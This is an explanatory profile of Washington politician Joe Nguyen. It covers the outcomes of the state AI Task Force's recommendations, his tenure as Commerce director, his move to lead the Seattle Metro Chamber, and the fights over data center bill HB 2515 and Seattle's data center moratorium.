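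Myers (2024) argued in *Senate Bill 5838, to create a government task force* that the Task Force would lead to regulation that undermines AI's benefits. Myers said regulating AI because people can misuse it would be like regulating the internet or the scientific process for the same reason.

By July 2026 the Task Force had made eleven recommendations, and the legislature had enacted four in whole or in part, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office (2026). Brewer (2026), a lobbyist for insurance agents, traced each one to its bill in *Washington State AI Task Force Final Report*, an update written for those agents.

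| Recommendation | Adopted | Result by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outlaw AI-made sexual abuse images of children even if no real child is identifiable | 2024 | Law (SB 5105) |
| Let only qualified clinicians deny care as medically unnecessary | 2025 | Law (SB 5395): AI can't be the sole basis for a denial |
| Make police disclose their use of AI | 2025 | Law in part (SB 6002): license plate readers only |
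| Regulate companion chatbots | 2026 | Law (HB 2225) |
| Make those who build or use high-risk AI manage its risks and disclose how | 2025 | HB 2157 and SB 6284 stalled |
| Make developers describe their training data | 2025 | HB 1168 stalled |
| Fund grants for small AI businesses | 2025 | HB 1833 passed the House and died in the Senate |
| Create a group to write guidelines for AI at work | 2025 | A proposed amendment to HB 1833 failed |
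| Adopt the AI principles of NIST, the federal standards agency | 2025 | No bill |
| Spend more on science and technology education | 2025 | No bill |
| Create a permanent advisory body on new technology | 2026 | No bill |

The Task Force had less influence than the count of four laws out of eleven recommendations suggests. It adopted the chatbot recommendation on April 24, 2026, after that year's 60-day session had ended, so it was endorsing a bill the legislature had already passed. Legislators had also introduced the health care bill in the 2025 session, months before the Task Force took a position on it.

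The clearest success is SB 5105, which came from the only recommendation the Task Force made while Nguyen was a member. A 2024 law covered fabricated images only if they showed an identifiable child, a condition that made the law hard to enforce. The Task Force recommended removing it. The Senate passed the bill in 2025, but it stalled in a House committee and did not become law until 2026.

The critics' case also has some support. Washington legislators passed only one AI bill in 2025, HB 1205, which makes it a crime to use forged likenesses to defraud or harass. That year, 27 states enacted 73 AI laws. GeekWire noted that California and Colorado already had broad rules in place while Washington was still collecting recommendations.

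But this doesn't show that the Task Force caused the delay. Legislators introduced bills on training data, workplace AI and grants in 2025 without waiting for its advice. In 2026 they passed HB 1170, on disclosing AI-made content, though the Task Force had never recommended it. And Hasegawa's bills had failed before the Task Force existed.

The Task Force has had the least success with general rules for companies. HB 2157 would require developers and users of high-risk AI to take "reasonable care" against discrimination in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. Courts could order a company to change its practices but not award damages. The bill failed in 2026 even with that limit, though Brewer expects it to return in 2027.

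The delay argument is strongest for automated government decisions, the subject of Hasegawa's bills. In December 2025 a subcommittee was still working on a recommendation about how state agencies should buy and use AI. It planned to include this in the final report, but it isn't among the report's eleven recommendations. The Task Force's proposals on police and high-risk AI address some of the same issues, but five years after the 2021 work group agreed on what agencies should do, Washington still had no general law requiring them to do it.

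## Commerce director and Seattle chamber chief: growth, taxes and data centers

Governor-elect Bob Ferguson chose Nguyen in December 2024 to run the Department of Commerce, the Washington State agency for housing, energy, economic development and business programs. Nguyen told Cruz of the Northwest Asian Weekly that he and Ferguson were "good friends" who had worked together on policy and campaign events. He started on January 15, 2025. A year later he left to lead the Seattle Metro Chamber, and within weeks he was campaigning against a bill to regulate data centers.

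### A year at Commerce

Nguyen took over a department with about 750 employees and more than 100 programs, according to the Washington State Department of Commerce's *Former state senator Joe Nguyễn hits the ground running at Commerce Department*. The agency put its two-year budget at roughly $8.7 billion. The Washington State Standard, a news site, reported $7.9 billion when he left, possibly for a different budget period.

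A director has less freedom than those numbers suggest, because the legislature creates and funds programs, and the governor appoints the director and sets priorities. In his farewell newsletter, *Commerce Updates*, Nguyễn (2026) wrote that the agency had nearly tripled since 2020 because the legislature kept giving it more to do. The director decides how to run the agency and can approve or withdraw individual grants.

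Nguyen used that last power in 2025, in a dispute over tidal energy. Commerce had conditionally awarded $1.37 million to Aquantis, a California company that wanted to test a 33-foot underwater turbine in Skagit Bay, north of Seattle. The Swinomish Indian Tribal Community objected that it had learned of the tests only a few months in advance and that they would take place near its treaty fishing grounds, on a salmon migration route. Aquantis replied that federal and state agencies had found the tests needed no permits, Breda reported in *WA pulls funding for Puget Sound tidal energy project*. Two senior staff members advised Nguyen to withdraw the grant, which was about a quarter of the project's funding. He agreed, and the project stopped.

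There was little evidence about the turbine's likely effects. Nobody had seen a tidal device hit a marine mammal or seabird, but none of the earlier tests had taken place in these waters. The stronger case for withdrawing the money was procedural. In *Commerce rescinds funding for tidal energy project after tribal objections*, the Washington State Department of Commerce acknowledged that it was responsible for consulting tribes and should not leave this to contractors. Nguyen said that building clean energy faster depended on involving tribes early.

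Most of the achievements he listed in his newsletter were internal. He had made 99 visits around the state and set up a division to help organizations of any size with contracting. Closing one office and shrinking two others would save more than $500,000 a year, a small sum for an agency with a budget in the billions. He wrote almost nothing about affordable housing, one of the agency's largest responsibilities and a top priority for Ferguson, though a year is a short time to show results there.

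While still a senator, Nguyen helped lead the 2024 push for state money for AI House, a center for AI startups on Seattle's waterfront. AI2 Incubator, a Seattle startup organization and venture firm, runs the center. Nguyen's push followed a late-night phone call with colleagues in 2023 about how the state should respond to AI's economic effects. GeekWire's *AI House in downtown Seattle will serve as a hub* put the state's contribution at $800,000, but GeekWire's *Inside Seattle's AI House* later reported $400,000, which went through Commerce to cover real estate, plus $210,000 from the city. The legislature approved the money in the same session that it created the AI Task Force, so Nguyen was promoting the industry while asking the state to study its risks.

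### From public official to business advocate

In December 2025 Nguyen told Commerce employees that he was leaving. He wrote that he had accepted a new job, which he didn't name, "because it was the right thing to do for my family" and would be working closer to home. The Washington State Standard reported that he was the first member of Ferguson's cabinet to quit, though others had retired. Ferguson said Nguyen had received "an offer he couldn't refuse" and would be welcome back.

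The Seattle Metropolitan Chamber of Commerce (2025) announced his appointment on December 29. Girmay Zahilay, who had just become King County Executive, called him "collaborative, pragmatic, and smart as hell". Nguyen had run for that office in 2021. Sarah Clifthorne, the deputy director of Commerce, became interim director on January 20, 2026 (Washington Governor's Office, *Governor Ferguson appoints Sarah Clifthorne to serve as interim Commerce Director*). Nguyen took over the chamber at the end of that month.

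He later told GeekWire that he also made the move because, while at Commerce, he had grown worried about a "divide" between state legislators and business and thought he could help each side understand the other.

Nguyen chaired the state Senate committee that handles technology bills until January 2025, then spent a year running the Department of Commerce, which works on energy policy. He now lobbies for companies that those bills and policies affect.

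### Growth and Seattle's payroll tax

Nguyen's main argument in 2026 was that Washington needs a growing economy to pay for its "fantastic values". "Even if you're uber-progressive", he told GeekWire, "you need to have rich people to tax."

His main example was JumpStart, Seattle's payroll tax on large businesses, which helps pay for affordable housing. By his account, it provided almost all the growth in the city budget since 2019, and about ten companies, one of them very large, paid most of it. If that company moved even some of its jobs away, the city would have to cut services or find the money elsewhere. He pointed to Bellevue, across Lake Washington, where Amazon has expanded and OpenAI and xAI have opened engineering offices. He thought companies were choosing Bellevue partly because of Seattle's taxes and its rhetoric about technology firms. The city "vilified" these firms, he said,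 while asking them to pay for everything.

If his figures are right, the budget is at risk, but that doesn't mean the tax is too high. In a city dominated by a few companies, a tax on large employers will always come from those few. Seattle could manage the risk by saving more in good years, whereas cutting the tax would force it to replace the revenue or spend less. His claim about Bellevue is harder to check. He conceded that King County's economy was still growing strongly, but the county includes both cities, so its growth can't show whether Seattle is losing jobs to Bellevue.

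In a letter to Seattle Metropolitan Chamber of Commerce members, Nguyen compared the region with Detroit, Pittsburgh and Cleveland, which once seemed just as secure. He attributed those cities' decline to complacency and to shifts such as globalization and automation, so the comparison is a better argument for a wider mix of industries than for lower taxes. He also argued that large and small firms depend on each other, because a big employer's expansion brings work to suppliers and restaurants.

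Supporters of higher taxes answer that cutting budgets also does damage. In *Gregoire and Locke Speaks for Oligarchs, Not the Democratic Base*, Burbank (2026) argued that the records of two former Democratic governors, Christine Gregoire and Gary Locke, showed the damage austerity does. Gregoire and Locke had accused their party of lacking budget discipline. The same objection applies to Nguyen's warning about an empty treasury, since a treasury can also run short because a government taxes too little.

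In his November op-ed, Nguyen credited San Francisco's progress to Mayor Daniel Lurie's leadership and praised his handling of open-air drug markets and the city's new sobering center. He argued that Seattle had the talent and resources to make similar progress.

### What House Bill 2515 would have required

The sharpest disagreement of Nguyen's first year at the chamber was over data centers, which house the computers that run online services and AI. Washington has about 126 data centers and related sites. Regional planners expect data centers and chip factories to add 2,200 average megawatts of demand across the Northwest by 2030, or as much as 4,800 with high growth, according to the Data Center Workgroup's *Preliminary Report* (2025).

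Ferguson had set up that 33-member workgroup in February 2025, and its report provided the background for House Bill 2515, which Representative Beth Doglio introduced in January 2026. Nguyen wasn't a member, but two officials from his agency were, and one chaired its energy subgroup. The bill he opposed was therefore based partly on work his own staff had helped lead.

The bill covered data centers with a contracted demand of 20 megawatts or more. The Washington State Legislature's *Second Substitute House Bill 2515* (2026), a committee version from February 9, shows how it would have worked for a company planning a new one:

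- **Price:** The local utility would first need an approved tariff, meaning a set of rates and terms, for data centers. The company would pay the full cost of its connection and power.
- **Contract:** It would normally sign up for at least 10 years and post collateral. If it used less power than planned, it would still pay for the infrastructure built to serve it. If it left early, it would owe an exit fee.
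- **Emergencies:** It would have to cut its power use when the grid was in trouble.
- **Disclosure:** It would publish its expected energy and water use before or when it applied for permits, then report its actual use every year.
- **Clean power:** From 2031, at least 80 percent of its power would have to come from clean sources that began operating in 2026 or later. From 2046, all of it would have to be clean.

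A utility could leave out some of the contract terms if it explained in writing why they wouldn't help protect other customers. Publicly owned utilities could also refuse to serve a data center that threatened to raise other customers' bills or make their service less reliable.

The House amended the bill and passed it 51 to 41 in February, with six Democrats opposed and no Republicans in favor. Starting in 2028, the House version would also have stopped data centers from benefiting from free carbon allowances under the Climate Commitment Act, GeekWire reported. When Nguyen left the Senate, he claimed a role in passing that law.

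### The case against the bill

Nguyen wrote his op-ed with Heather Kurtenbach, who leads the state's council of construction unions. They called the bill "well-intentioned" but said it singled out one kind of customer when the real problem was a shortage of clean power and transmission lines. They described data centers as critical infrastructure, like roads and ports, and as a source of well-paid construction jobs. They warned that if Washington seemed unwelcoming, the investment would go elsewhere and people would use just as many digital services.

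Quincy, a farming town in central Washington, supports their point about jobs and revenue. Its city administrator, Patrick Haley, testified against the bill and said property taxes from data centers had helped pay for a high school and a police station. He called it "the Quincy miracle".

Doglio's main concern was who would pay. If a utility builds power lines and buys electricity for a data center that then closes or uses less than expected, other customers can end up covering the cost. Tacoma Public Utilities, which would have had to apply the rules, called the bill a "reasonable response".

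Nguyễn and Kurtenbach replied that large users already had to pay their full costs and that regulators could already protect households. The Data Center Workgroup, which included Kurtenbach, agreed that such powers existed but split over whether they were enough, so the matter was less settled than the two made it sound. A majority of the workgroup recommended new rates that would make large customers pay for any generation and transmission built for them.

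The best evidence for Nguyen's side came from the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, which cited a study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group in its dissent from the workgroup's findings. The study found that average electricity prices fell between 2019 and 2024 in states where demand grew significantly. Prices can fall because a large new customer helps pay for the existing grid. But this depends on the grid having spare capacity, and the workgroup found that Washington's power system was already constrained. New demand there is more likely to require expensive new lines and power plants.

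James Hove of the environmental group Climate Solutions told GeekWire that the bill mostly turned companies' own promises into law. He argued that if data centers already pay their way, a rule requiring it should cost them little. That doesn't answer every objection, because the clean power and emergency rules went beyond paying a fair price. The industry warned that hospitals and 911 centers rely on data centers that can't just switch off.

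The warning that investment will move elsewhere is only partly an argument against the bill. Worldwide demand might not change, but a data center built in Virginia wouldn't raise electric bills in Tacoma. One built in Oregon might, because utilities across the Northwest share transmission lines and buy power from the same markets.

Nguyen was right that the state needs to build clean energy faster, but that takes years. The workgroup blamed the slow pace on land, permits, equipment delays and a shortage of transmission. His tidal energy decision showed that local objections can also stop a project. HB 2515 dealt with who would pay in the meantime.

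### How the bill died

Legislators weakened the bill as it advanced. An amendment slashed a state fee on data centers that would have raised more than $30 million a year, partly to pay for insulating poor families' homes. Senator Manka Dhingra then drafted a version without the requirement that data centers build and use their own renewable power, according to KUOW's *It's lights out for Washington Legislature's effort to regulate data centers*.

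Even that version died without a vote on March 2, 2026, when the Senate Ways and Means Committee let a deadline pass (Ford, 2026, *It's lights out for WA Legislature's effort to regulate data centers*). Nguyen had been the committee's vice chair until he left the Senate. Senator Sharon Shewmake, who sponsored the Senate version, told Government Technology that the full Senate didn't have the votes to pass it.

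It is unclear how much Nguyen contributed, because the chamber was one of many opponents. Microsoft and Amazon took no official position, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company shared the bill's "intent". Nguyen's facial recognition bill had matched Microsoft's position in 2020, but this time he was more openly opposed than the company was. But Doglio accused big technology companies of making promises in press releases and then lobbying against rules that would hold them to those promises.

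The legislature did pass a narrower bill, SB 5982, which clarifies that large power users must meet the same clean energy deadlines as utilities, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Washington Legislature Punts Comprehensive Data Center Legislation to Next Year* (2026). Doglio planned to keep working on the larger bill for the 2027 session.

### Seattle's moratorium

In Seattle, four companies had approached the city's public utility about building five large data centers, which together could have drawn up to 369 megawatts, about a third of the city's average use. Two of the companies had withdrawn by mid-May, when Axios asked Nguyen about a proposed one-year ban (*Seattle weighs pause on large data centers*, 2026). He worried that the city was choosing policies that were "more symbolic than they are functional". He said the projects would go elsewhere and people could see the ban as "another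 attack on the technology industry".

The city council passed the moratorium unanimously on June 9, 2026. It stops applications for new data centers with a capacity above 20 megavolt-amperes, roughly the load of 16,000 homes, while the city studies their effects and writes permanent rules. The council can extend it by six months. About 30 smaller data centers already in the city are exempt, and each can expand by up to 20 megavolt-amperes.

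Council President Joy Hollingsworth described the pause as "doing our homework" before making long-term decisions, according to the Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework*. Councilmember Eddie Lin, the main sponsor, said residents shouldn't subsidize large companies' profits from AI.

Some of what happened at the vote supports Nguyen's description. Debora Juarez, who sponsored the accompanying policy resolution, presented the vote as the city's position on AI itself, and drew cheers when she said she would end the development of both AI and data centers if she had the power. Amazon and Microsoft run no data centers in the city, as GeekWire's *This is Seattle's position on AI* pointed out, so the moratorium had little direct effect on the companies people were angriest about. The Seattle Times' August opinion piece *Seattle's data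 center moratorium* (2026) also called it symbolic.

But the moratorium also had a practical purpose. Companies had proposed data centers that Seattle's city-owned utility would have had to supply. Although sending a project elsewhere does little for the climate, it can spare the utility the cost of serving it. Eleven days before the vote, the developer Digital Realty had applied to build a data center downtown, and it was unclear whether the moratorium could stop that project. The council expects to receive permanent zoning rules in early 2027.
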